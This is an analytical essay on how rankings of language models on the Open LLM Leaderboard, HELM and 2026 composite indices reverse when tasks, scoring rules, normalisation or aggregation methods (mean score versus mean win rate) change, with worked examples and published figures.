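
While DROP was still in the average, a user complained on the leaderboard's discussion pages that Qwen 14B now ranked above Falcon 180B, a model with about thirteen times as many parameters. In the user's informal tests, Falcon was far better at everything. The user blamed DROP, where Qwen had scored 20 points higher. The average covered seven tasks, so this gap raised Qwen's average by 20/7, or about 2.9 points, relative to Falcon's.

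According to the complaint, Qwen was also 10 points behind on both ARC and WinoGrande, a total deficit of 20 points that cancels its advantage on DROP. If the rounded figures are right, Qwen's overall lead must have come from the other four tasks, on which its total margin was x points. With DROP in the suite, Qwen led by x/7 points. Without DROP, its margin would have been (x − 20)/6 points, which is negative if x is less than 20. DROP therefore reversed the pair's order if x was between 0 and 20. This seems likely, since a larger x would mean that Qwen beat Falcon by more than 5 points on average over those four tasks.

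This is one user's report, but Hugging Face's analysis supports part of it. Falcon 180B and Mistral 7B were among the models that scored lower on DROP than their other results suggested, while Yi-34B and TigerBot-70B had high DROP scores in line with their averages. However, if the user meant the pretrained versions of Qwen and Falcon, the complaint fits poorly with Fourrier's statement that the ranking of pretrained models had almost stayed the same.

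In *Why is this LLM so good at DROP?*, a user noted that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from the SynthIA series had become the highest-scoring model of its size after the additions. It scored about 35 points higher on DROP than the previous leader, a difference that adds 5 points to a seven-task average. The user's own tests had put SynthIA above average but not ahead of its rivals in any category. Another user suggested that training the model to break questions down step by step had improved its reading comprehension. The stopping rule is a simpler explanation, because a model that happened to end its output right after the answer would have avoided most of the penalty. Hugging Face did not publish an analysis of this model, so either explanation could be right.

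### Abilities and scoring faults

A reversal is informative if B scores higher on the new task because it is better at what the organisers want to test, and faulty if B scores higher because of how they prompt the models, stop their output or mark their answers. The condition d > n × g is the same in both cases, and readers cannot tell from the final ranking which has occurred.

Hugging Face became suspicious because DROP scores did not correlate with scores on the older tasks. This was a sensible warning sign but not proof of a fault, because a task that tests a new ability should also rank the models somewhat differently. Organisers who accepted only tasks that agreed with the existing average would learn little from adding them. Stronger evidence came from reading the outputs, which contained correct answers that had earned no credit, and from marking the same outputs in a different way,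 since any resulting change in the order of the models must come from the marking.

Some cases depend on what the organisers want to know. A model that solves a problem correctly but ignores an instruction about how to present the answer deserves a low score on a test of following instructions. The same low score would be misleading on a maths test, although someone who wants to feed the answers into another program might care about both skills. Berriche and colleagues also gave scoring conventions as the main explanation for the weak agreement between similar cybersecurity tasks, so the difficulty is not limited to DROP.

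DROP's faults were found quickly because they affected most models. GSM8K, which had a similar fault that affected fewer models, stayed in the average until June 2024. The harness ended a model's answer at a colon, so a model that introduced its calculation with a phrase ending in a colon could have the rest of its answer cut off. Because the average covered six tasks, a model that should have scored 60 on GSM8K but scored 0 lost 10 points from its average.

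### Version 2: a new suite in June 2024

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced the replacement of the whole suite and gave three reasons for it. Models had reached ordinary human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Some tasks also contained errors, including wrong answers in MMLU and a faulty stopping rule in GSM8K.

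Version 2 also had six tasks. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question instead of MMLU's four. GPQA contains doctorate-level science questions. MuSR consists of murder mysteries and other puzzles, each about 1,000 words long. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest questions from a collection of school maths competition problems. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as including a certain keyword. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) combines 23 reasoning and language subtasks but counts as one task on the leaderboard. A later section covers a study of manipulated rankings that uses BBH results.

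Replacing every task removes a model's lead on the old tasks from the calculation, whereas adding tasks keeps it. The old order then survives only to the extent that the models' strengths carry over to the new tasks. Five models from the old top ten kept what the maintainers called a relatively stable position: Qwen2-72B-Instruct (first in the new ranking), Llama-3-70B-Instruct (second), Yi-1.5-34B-Chat (fourth), Command R+ (fifth) and Smaug-72B (sixth). Microsoft's Phi-3-medium came third. Phi-3-small, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and two versions of Qwen1.5-110B filled the places from seventh to tenth.

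How much the ranking changed overall is less clear. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the new leaderboard painted "a very different picture" from the old one. Hugging Face did not define "relatively stable". It had also started with a selection of prominent models, whereas the old leaderboard ranked more than 7,000. When models are ranked by mean score, leaving some out cannot reverse the order of any two that remain, but it can change their places. A model could move from tenth to sixth only because Hugging Face had not yet run four of the models above it.

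The gap between the top two models was unusually large. Qwen2-72B-Instruct averaged 43.02 points and Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 36.67, a difference of 6.35. Over six tasks, that adds up to about 38 points, so a seventh task would have reversed their order only if Llama had outscored Qwen2 on it by more than 38 points.

The new tasks partly measured the same abilities as the old ones. Hugging Face found that results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA correlated reasonably well with the old MMLU scores, as did results on MATH Level 5 with GSM8K scores. Some models were exceptions on the maths tasks. A first group, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K because of the stopping rule but did decently on the harder MATH problems. If such a model overtook a rival in version 2 for this reason, the reversal corrected an earlier fault. A second group had scored high on GSM8K but scored close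 to 0 on MATH. The cause could be contamination on the old task, a real weakness on difficult problems, or another scoring fault.

IFEval's format favours chat models and others trained to follow instructions over pretrained models, and the task makes up a sixth of the average. This may suit chatbot users, but it makes the overall ranking less useful to someone choosing a pretrained model to build on. The maintainers recommended MMLU-Pro and GPQA to readers interested mainly in knowledge.

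### Normalised scores and their hidden weights

Version 2 also changed the scale. All scores on the old leaderboard were raw, as a maintainer confirmed in reply to Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. A model that guesses at random gets about 50 percent on a test with two options and 25 percent on one with four, so the same raw score can represent very different levels of ability. The new leaderboard set random guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 100. The formula in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* is

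normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance level) / (100 − chance level)

with the result set to 0 if the raw score is below the chance level. A raw GPQA score of 60, for example, becomes 100 × (60 − 25) / 75 = 46.67. For MuSR and BBH, Hugging Face normalises each subtask separately and then averages the results.

Subtracting the chance level doesn't change the gap between two models that both score above it, but dividing by (100 − chance level) widens the gap. Normalisation therefore affects their order in the same way as giving more weight to tasks with few answer options.

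| Task | Chance level | A raw gap of 1 point becomes |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, MATH Level 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 1.11 |
| GPQA | 25 | 1.33 |
| MuSR, object placement | 20 | 1.25 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 33.3 | 1.50 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 50 | 2.00 |

Suppose model A scores 30 on a task with written answers and 60 on a task with two options, while model B scores 20 and 68. The raw averages are 45 for A and 44 for B. Normalising changes the two-option scores to 20 and 36, so the averages become 25 and 28. B is now ahead because normalising doubles its 8-point lead on the two-option task.

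The method multiplies the gaps between models' scores by a factor that depends on a task's chance level, not on how hard its questions are. MATH Level 5 was one of the two hardest tasks in the suite, but its gaps stayed the same size because its chance level is 0. The maintainer Alina Lozovskaia was therefore only partly right when she said, in an interview for InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison*, that the method gives more weight to harder benchmarks, on which models perform close to random.

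Normalisation widened the GPQA gap between two versions of Llama 3 70B. The pretrained version had a normalised score of 19.67 and the instruction-tuned version had 4.92, which correspond to raw scores of about 39.8 and 28.7. The raw gap of 11.1 points would have lowered the tuned version's six-task average by about 1.8 points relative to the pretrained version's, but the normalised gap lowered it by 2.5 points.

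The maintainers illustrated the change with an example. Model A scores 0 on a task with written answers and 52 on a two-option task. Model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. After normalisation, A has 0 and 4, for an average of 2. B keeps its 10 on the first task and gets 0 on the second, because 40 is below the chance level of 50. Its average is 5, so B now leads.

The rule that sets scores below chance to 0 causes this reversal. Without it, B's second score would be −20 and its average −5, and A would still lead. The extra weight on the two-option task is not the cause, since A is the better model on that task and gains from it. The maintainers defend the rule by arguing that 40 and 52 are both roughly what a guessing model might get. That is reasonable for a short test. On a test with 100 items, the standard error of a guessing model's score is 5 points, so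 40 is two standard errors below chance. With 1,000 items, it would be more than six standard errors below, and the cause would probably be something other than bad luck, such as a misread answer format.

### Separating the tasks from the other changes

The new tasks were not the only change that could have caused reversals between the two versions. Hugging Face also changed the scale and moved to a newer version of the harness. The maintainers had checked the task implementations by hand and corrected inconsistent example prompts and overly strict stopping rules. They had also added support for chat templates, the fixed formats in which chat models expect to receive a conversation. In November 2023, a user had asked whether models such as Yi could use their own instruction format, because they gave much better results with it, and Fourrier had replied that the leaderboard did not allow this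 yet. A chat model could therefore have risen in version 2 even if the tasks had stayed the same.

The effect of normalisation would be easy to isolate. The old results are still public, so anyone could normalise them and see which pairs of models change order. Comparing raw and normalised averages on the new tasks would show the same for version 2. The effect of the new prompts and stopping rules is harder to measure, because it requires running the old tasks again in the new harness. Zhang and Hardt's figures for this leaderboard, in a later section, measure its sensitivity to deliberate changes and do not separate these causes either.

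The November 2023 additions come closer to a controlled experiment, because the four original tasks stayed in the suite, the leaderboard still averaged raw scores, and the models were the same. The main flaw was DROP, one of the added tasks.

### The same fault in the new maths task

MATH Level 5 also had a scoring problem. The model had to end its answer with a fixed sentence, and the old scorer extracted the result from that sentence and compared it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that many models solved the problem but worded that sentence differently, so the scorer found no answer. Even when a model used the required wording, the scorer mishandled some results, such as intervals and percentages, and did not treat 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

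*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) collected scores from the leaderboard before the repair, and these scores show the effect on the ranking. The table compares the raw scores of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its predecessor on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| BBH | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPQA | 0.38 | 0.37 |
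| MuSR | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Mean of these five | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Mean of all six | 0.493 | 0.542 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct leads Qwen2 by a total of 0.08 on the other five tasks, which is more than rounding could account for. Qwen2 leads by 0.37 on MATH, so adding that task reverses their order. When SandInTheDunes asked about the result in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a maintainer attributed the low MATH score to the model not following the answer format of the examples. Qwen2.5 would have stayed ahead with a MATH score above 0.30, provided that Qwen2's score remained at 0.38.

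In February 2025 Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with a more flexible scorer, Math-Verify. The models gained an average of 4.66 points on the task, or 61 more correct answers out of 1,324. The ranking changed because the gains were uneven. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, mainly because the old scorer could not parse the box notation DeepSeek models used for their answers.

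The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but others below them moved considerably, and some rose by 200 places or more. Two hundred places is about 5 percent of the list. Many models have nearly the same average, so a few points on one task can move a model past many others.

The leaderboard had no new tasks or models, and its formula for the average was the same. Unlike rescaling scores, changing how answers are marked can change the order of the models on a task, so it can reverse the ranking of two models under the mean win rate as well as under the mean score.

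When version 2 opened, Hugging Face noticed that chat models sometimes scored much lower on MATH than the pretrained models they came from. It suggested that some fine-tuning harms mathematical ability, perhaps by making models too verbose. The later repair casts doubt on this interpretation, because some of those models may have been able to solve the problems but presented their answers differently.

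### Closure in March 2025

Hugging Face stopped accepting submissions a month after the repair. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the date as 13 March 2025 and cites the maintainers' explanation that models were improving in reasoning and agentic work (multi-step tasks done with tools), abilities the six benchmarks did not assess. By then Hugging Face had evaluated more than 11,000 models over the two versions.

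The maintainers had added tasks in 2023 out of the same concern about missing abilities, but this time they ended the ranking. The day after the closure, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was retired and recommended specialised alternatives, including one for agents and one for models that process images. Some users objected. One wrote that developers of small fine-tuned models no longer had a place to compare their work, and that Hugging Face should have kept the leaderboard and changed its datasets every few months. This would have kept the tasks fresh, but each change would have caused new reversals.

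Hugging Face has since moved to separate rankings. *Community Evals* (2026) introduced leaderboards for individual benchmark datasets, to which anyone can submit results. A new dataset gets its own ranking, so adding it cannot change the order of models on any other dataset. Readers who want to know which model is best overall have to combine the rankings themselves, and their answer will depend on which datasets they include and how they weight them.

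## HELM: rankings by win rate as scenarios change

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by mean score from its opening to its closure. Stanford's HELM ranked them by mean win rate in its first two general editions and by mean score in the third, and its organisers changed the set of tasks, which they call scenarios, each time. HELM's history therefore shows how win rate, an ordinal rule, worked in practice as the organisers added and removed scenarios.

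### The original suite of 2022

Before HELM, developers chose which datasets to test their models on. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) that the average model had results on only 17.9 percent of the 16 scenarios that became HELM's core. They raised that figure to 96 percent by running 30 models under the same conditions.

A scenario specifies a task, the kind of text and the language. Nine of the core scenarios test question answering, two test information retrieval and two test summarisation. The other three are IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive), CivilComments (detecting toxic comments) and RAFT (a collection of text-classification problems). Where possible, Liang and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each scenario.

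HELM compared the models head to head on every metric except efficiency, which gives six rankings. Most readers treat the accuracy ranking as HELM's result. In that ranking, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first and won more than 90 percent of its comparisons. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came second, and an Anthropic model a tenth of that size came third.

Another 26 "targeted" scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or memorising copyrighted text. They did not count towards the core ranking, so Stanford could add more without changing it. Some targeted scenarios ranked the models very differently. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was consistently among the five best on three collections of text that test how well a model predicts the next words. In the core ranking, every model that won clearly more than half of its comparisons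 had at least 50 billion parameters. Moving those three scenarios into the core would have lifted GPT-J past some larger models, though not necessarily for a good reason, since some models' training data included one of the collections, The Pile.

Liang and colleagues called some scenarios "core" only because they measured a range of metrics on them, not because they considered them more fundamental than the others. A reader who treats the core ranking as a general verdict on the models is therefore relying on a distinction made for a different purpose.

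### HELM Lite: eleven scenarios out, five in

The original evaluation took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time. In December 2023, Liang and colleagues launched HELM Lite as a cheaper successor. They kept five core scenarios, dropped eleven and added five others.

| | Original (2022) | Lite (2023) | Capabilities (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in the ranking | 16 | 10 | 5 |
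| Models at launch | 30 | 31 | 22 |
| Aggregation rule | Mean win rate | Mean win rate | Mean score |
| Kept from the previous ranking | – | NarrativeQA, NaturalQuestions (two versions), OpenbookQA, MMLU | None |
| New to the ranking | – | MATH, GSM8K, LegalBench, MedQA, WMT14 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, WildBench, Omni-MATH |

Liang and colleagues explained only some of the cuts. They dropped the two information-retrieval scenarios because they were very expensive to run. They stopped measuring calibration because many newer models no longer disclosed the probabilities it requires, and they stopped measuring robustness and fairness because both had correlated closely with accuracy. They gave no specific reason for dropping the other nine scenarios, which include BoolQ, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, but the 2022 results suggest some possible reasons. Automatic scores on the two summarisation scenarios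 had mostly failed to reflect differences in quality, and OPT 175B, one of the better models overall, had scored 50.1 percent on CivilComments, about the same as guessing.

Besides the scenarios for medicine, law and translation, Lite added two for maths. These were less new, since GSM8K had already been a targeted scenario. Including it in the ranking still gave maths more weight, because maths had no scenario of its own in the core but made up a fifth of Lite.

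Lite also gives each model only one set of worked examples, whereas the original used three different sets and averaged the scores. For most models this makes little difference on a typical scenario. But on the version of NaturalQuestions that supplies the relevant passage, which Lite kept, the median gap between a model's best and worst sets was 17 points. The older OpenAI model davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that single results would vary more, but hoped that the aggregate would still be stable.

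GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 on Lite, and Liang and colleagues attributed this to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well. They marked answers strictly on format because, they argued, a program reading the answers would need the right format. Lite's ranking therefore partly measures how well a model follows the prompt's instructions. Hugging Face faced the same choice about format with its maths tasks.

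### HELM Capabilities: a new suite and a new rule

For the March 2025 edition, Xu and colleagues chose one scenario for each of five abilities: general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. They looked for scenarios that were recent, well made and not yet saturated. They kept none of Lite's ten scenarios, although they replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro and two easier maths scenarios with Omni-MATH.

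They also replaced the mean win rate with the mean score because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, as Liang and colleagues had already conceded in 2023, and because it is "sensitive to small variations in scenario scores that invert ranks".

With the mean score, large margins again affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues attributed Gemini 2.0 Flash's first place mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA but came second, trailing Gemini by a total of about 2.5 points over the five scenarios. If Gemini led by more than that on Omni-MATH, as their explanation implies, Claude had the higher total on the other four scenarios, and including Omni-MATH reversed the order of the two models.

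This edition is also the last for now. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the *Maintenance Mode Policy* of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. They still accept widely used scenarios and models into the code, so outsiders can extend a suite and compute their own rankings.

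### Why the editions cannot be compared directly

HELM released three suites in three years, but the rankings published at each launch share too few models for a clean comparison. Only text-davinci-002 appears in both the original ranking and Lite's, and a reversal requires at least two shared models. Lite and Capabilities have none in common. Both include a Mistral 7B and a Mixtral 8x7B, but Lite tested the base versions and Capabilities tested versions tuned to follow instructions.

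Even if Lite and Capabilities had models in common, they would differ in prompting as well as scenarios. Lite showed each model up to five worked examples, while Capabilities gave none for its multiple-choice scenarios and asked the model to reason step by step. Prompting can affect scores more than the questions do. In the 2022 study, OPT 175B scored 79.1 percent on HellaSwag when the prompt presented each answer option separately and 30.2 percent when it listed all the options together.

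Xu and colleagues collected MMLU-Pro scores from several leaderboards, and these show the same problem within one task.

| Model | HELM Capabilities | Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro's own leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.639 | 0.479 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.553 | 0.514 | 0.716 |

Llama leads by almost 9 points on HELM and trails on the other two. The setups differ in ways the names don't show. For example, HELM ran both models in compressed "Turbo" versions and drew 1,000 items from about 12,000. Such a gap between two editions of a suite would look like the effect of new tasks to anyone comparing only the final rankings.

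A fair test would compare models that were run on both suites, use the same aggregation rule for both, and keep the prompts the same for any scenario that was retained. HELM's leaderboards are still online with scores for each scenario, so the first two conditions could be met where the later leaderboards include the same models.

### A one-point gap that reverses two models

An example illustrates the second of Xu and colleagues' reasons. Suppose eleven models have run on nine scenarios, so each has been in 90 comparisons, ten per scenario. Model A has won 63 and model B has won 59, giving them mean win rates of 0.70 and 0.66. The organisers then add a tenth scenario on which seven models finish within one point of each other, with B first and A seventh. B wins all ten of its new comparisons and A wins four. Out of 100 comparisons, B now has 69 wins and A has 67, so B leads by 0.69 to 0.67.

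With mean scores instead, a one-point lead on the new scenario would move B ahead of A only if A's average lead over the first nine scenarios was below 1/9 of a point. The win rate is more sensitive because it counts places. A was four wins ahead, and B gains one win on A for every place it finishes above A on the new scenario, so finishing five places higher puts B ahead regardless of the gap in points.

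On a leaderboard with 37 models and 16 scenarios, a lead of 0.01 in mean win rate equals 5.76 head-to-head wins (0.01 × 16 × 36). The trailing model moves ahead if it finishes six places above the other on a seventeenth scenario.

When models are this close, their order on the new scenario is largely due to chance. HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities use at most 1,000 items per scenario. With 1,000 items, a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the first and seventh models in the example. A different draw of items could have put A first and B seventh, and A would have led by 0.73 to 0.63.

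Ranking by mean win rate does the most harm when scenarios are saturated. If every good model scores between 94 and 95 percent on a scenario, that scenario hardly affects a ranking by mean score. It still counts as much as any other scenario toward the mean win rate, because the models are still ranked from first to last. Organisers who rank by win rate therefore have more reason to remove saturated scenarios than those who rank by mean score.

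### A thirty-point gap that doesn't

In the opposite case, where two models have adjacent ranks but very different scores, the win rate is more stable than the mean score. Suppose that on the tenth scenario B comes first with 80 points and A comes second with 50. B again wins ten comparisons, but A wins nine, so A stays ahead by 0.72 to 0.69. Under the mean score, B's 30-point margin would put it ahead if A's average lead over the first nine scenarios was less than 30/9, or about 3.3 points.

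Margins of this size occur in the 2022 results, where text-davinci-002 scored 62.0 percent on TruthfulQA and the second-best model scored 36.2 percent. That 25.8-point gap adds 1.6 points to a mean score over the 16 core scenarios. It adds only about 0.002 to a mean win rate among 30 models, because it counts as a single place on one scenario. Limiting the effect of a large margin is desirable if the model saw the test items in training, but if the model learned to do something its rivals cannot, the win rate reflects little of that achievement.

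In a suite of n scenarios, each scenario can contribute at most 1/n to a model's mean win rate. The same limit applies to a mean of scores between 0 and 1. In practice, however, leading models' mean scores often lie within a few points of each other, so one unusual result can outweigh all the others, while win rates spread over much more of the available range.

The limit gives less protection against an unusually low score. If a scoring fault reduces A's score on the tenth scenario to zero, A wins no comparisons there. Its mean win rate is then 0.63, which puts it behind B.

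| Result on the tenth scenario | A's win rate | B's win rate | B leads on mean score if A's earlier lead was below |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first, A seventh, 1 point apart | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.11 points |
| A first, B seventh, 1 point apart | 0.73 | 0.63 | B cannot take the lead |
| B first, A second, 30 points apart | 0.72 | 0.69 | 3.3 points |
| B first with 80, A last with 0 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 8.9 points |

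### Resampling HELM's scenarios

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM Research studied, among other questions, how much HELM's ranking depended on its choice of scenarios. They took the scores of 37 models on the 16 core scenarios from an early version of the leaderboard and asked what would have happened to the ranking if Stanford had made a different, equally valid choice.

Since no such alternative suite existed, they simulated one with a bootstrap. They drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, returning each to the pool after drawing it, and recalculated the mean win rates. They did this 1,000 times and compared each result with the original. Their reliability measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement between the new and original results. It therefore measures the agreement one can count on rather than the average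 agreement.

They applied the measure to three uses of a leaderboard. For the full ranking, they measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For the choice of the best model, they calculated how often the top two models swapped places, then removed the leader and repeated the test so that the result would not depend on one pair. For the quality of each model, they measured how much its mean win rate changed.

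HELM's ranking, scores and winners all had low reliability with respect to the choice of scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that a different set of scenarios would quite likely have changed all three. Reliability fell drastically when they drew fewer scenarios, and they advise against dropping datasets to save money.

Each bootstrap draw of 16 contains about ten different scenarios on average, some of them two or three times. This removes some scenarios and changes the weights of others at once, so the bootstrap doesn't isolate the effect of adding one. Like the subset experiments, it also uses only HELM scenarios, so it probably understates how much the rankings would differ on an independently built suite.

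The choice of items affected the ranking much less. HELM used about 65,000 items, and a tenth of them produced nearly the same ranking. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend cutting items rather than scenarios. They built a version of HELM that tests a new model on a few items first and uses more only if the model seems likely to rank near the top, which reduces computation by up to 99.5 percent.

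Even with the full set of items, HELM could not reliably separate models ranked next to each other, and Perlitz and colleagues wrote that "discussing the top model is pointless" in HELM's state at the time. Models two places apart were easier to separate, and with a quarter of the computation they swapped order in fewer than 5 percent of reruns on average.

These findings suggest that later editions of HELM risked less stable rankings by using fewer scenarios. If scenarios vary as much as before, the random part of a model's average is 1.8 times as large with five scenarios as with 16. The five scenarios in HELM Capabilities may separate the models better, since Xu and colleagues avoided saturated ones, but the top two models were still almost tied.

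### Sixteen scenarios or forty datasets

Several core scenarios combine more than one dataset. HELM averages a model's scores on the datasets within a scenario before it compares models, so that a skill with many datasets does not dominate. When Perlitz and colleagues counted each of the 40 datasets as its own scenario, the chance that two neighbouring top models swap places fell from 22 to 14 percent. In their supporting charts, they vary the items rather than the scenarios, so these percentages apply to rerunning the same suite with different questions.

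The improvement fits the limit of 1/n, since a near tie on one dataset can now move a mean win rate by at most 1/40 instead of 1/16. But ungrouping also changes what the suite measures. In the list of 40, CivilComments appears nine times, once for all comments and eight times for comments that mention a particular group, and RAFT appears eleven times. Together they now make up half of the ranking, up from an eighth. The two summarisation datasets appear twice each, under two types of hardware, with identical rankings. The new order is steadier, but it mostly reflects a narrower ability, classifying short texts.

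Perlitz and colleagues argue that grouping datasets by scenario serves no purpose, because datasets from the same scenario do not rank the models more similarly than datasets from different ones. In their table of correlations, Kendall's tau between two different datasets never exceeds 0.43 and is often close to zero. Such low correlations are hard to reconcile with HELM's published results. If scenarios ranked the models almost independently, each model's high and low ranks would average out over 16 scenarios, and most mean win rates would lie between about 0.3 and 0.7. But in the original edition, text-davinci-002 was above 0.9 and YaLM was below 0.25. The table may contain an error, so it only weakly supports ungrouping the datasets.

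### Is the mean win rate easy to manipulate?

In the conference version of their paper, Perlitz and colleagues call the mean win rate "unreliable and gameable". "Gameable" refers mainly to the effect of adding models, such as the weaker relative of a top model that made HELM's top two swap places. A developer could exploit this effect by submitting many copies of its own model, each with one wrong sentence per scenario. Perlitz and colleagues do not expect anyone to do this deliberately, but point out that developers routinely release a model in several sizes, which has a similar effect.

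Missing results are another weakness, and this one does depend on the set of scenarios, because HELM averages a model's win rate over only those on which the model has a score. Suppose one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios and another has 0.8 on each. The second model leads by 0.8 to 0.6. If the first has no result on the third scenario, its average rises to 0.9 and it takes the lead. Adding the third scenario for the second model alone would leave the order wrong, and correcting it would require results for both models on all three. Mean scores computed from incomplete results have the same flaw.

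Perlitz and colleagues did not repeat their scenario experiment with the mean score, so their results do not show whether it would have made HELM's ranking more stable. The win rate does seem harder than the mean score to manipulate by training a model on the benchmark's subjects. Gordienko and colleagues used HELM's results on the 57 MMLU subjects to calculate how many subjects a developer would have to train on to bring a model to first place. Training on at most five would be enough for 13.64 percent of the models under the mean score, and for a smaller share under the mean win rate. The typical model also needed a larger part of the attainable improvement under the win rate. The interval around the 13.64 percent runs from 0 to 31.58, so the size of the win rate's advantage is uncertain.

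## Composite indices in 2026: Artificial Analysis and Epoch

HELM's editions shared too few models to show how its new tasks affected the ranking. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index allows a more direct test, because the company behind it rescores current models when it issues a new version. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI estimates each model's ability from whichever tasks the model has been tested on, and re-estimates all models together as results come in.

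### Tasks and weights from version 4.1 to version 5

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows, in percent, the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced for v4.1 in June and those listed on its methodology page for later versions.

| Task | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional assignments) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
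| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (workflows in business software) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 16 | 10 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | – | – | – | 15 |
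| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual questions) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 | – |
| HLE-Diamond (a new set of exam questions) | – | – | – | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR (questions on long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GDP.pdf (questions on professional PDFs) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |

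In v5.0, CritPt is a corrected and harder selection of the original problems.

The company replaced tasks mainly because of saturation and gaming. It dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, and to limit gaming it raised the weight on tasks with private questions or answers from 20 percent in v4.1 to 40 percent in v4.2 and 45 percent in v4.3.

Version 4.2 added two tasks, which took 25 percent of the weight, and also substantially reweighted the old ones. Shrinking the remaining old tasks in proportion would have left GDPval-AA with 16 percent and τ³-Banking with about 11. They got 10 and 5, while CritPt rose from 6 to 10. In all, about 15 percent of the total weight moved from some old tasks to others. Version 4.3 is a cleaner experiment because each of its two new tasks took the exact weight of the task it replaced.

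### Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra change places

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62 on v4.1.1 at its highest reasoning effort, called max, behind only Anthropic's best models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a day later. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Artificial Analysis' first assessment, which gave Astra 61 points, behind Muse Spark 1.3 (max).

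| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| v4.1.1 | 61 | 62 |
| v4.3 | 53 (max) | 48 |
| v5 | 57 (max) | 37 |

The passage Willison quoted doesn't give the effort setting for Astra's score of 61. It was probably max, since the same sentence compares Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, which was Sol's score at max. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Muse Spark 1.3*, based on v4.3.2, Astra scores 46 at low effort, 50 at medium, 51 at high, 52 at xhigh and 53 at max, while Muse Spark scores 48. The two models therefore switched ranks unless the original 61 came from the low setting.

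The reversal had apparently happened by 4 September. In its v4.2 announcement that day, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra next, with Meta as the third-ranked lab. The two tasks added in v4.3 therefore did not cause the reversal, though they may have widened the gap.

Both tasks added in v4.2 favoured Astra. On AA-Briefcase it ranked just above Muse Spark. On GDP.pdf it passed 33.2 percent of items, while the best model from outside OpenAI passed 26.2 percent, so Astra led Muse Spark by at least 7 points on that task, a difference of at least 0.7 points on the index. The reweighting probably helped Astra too. Muse Spark's 52 percent on τ³-Banking was the best result of any model when Meta released it, and v4.2 cut that task's weight from 14 percent to 5. If Astra had scored 10 points lower than Muse Spark on τ³-Banking, the lower weight alone would have closed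 0.9 points of Astra's deficit of about 1 point on the index. We can't tell whether the new tasks would have reversed the pair at the old weights without Astra's τ³-Banking score or Muse Spark's scores on the later tasks.

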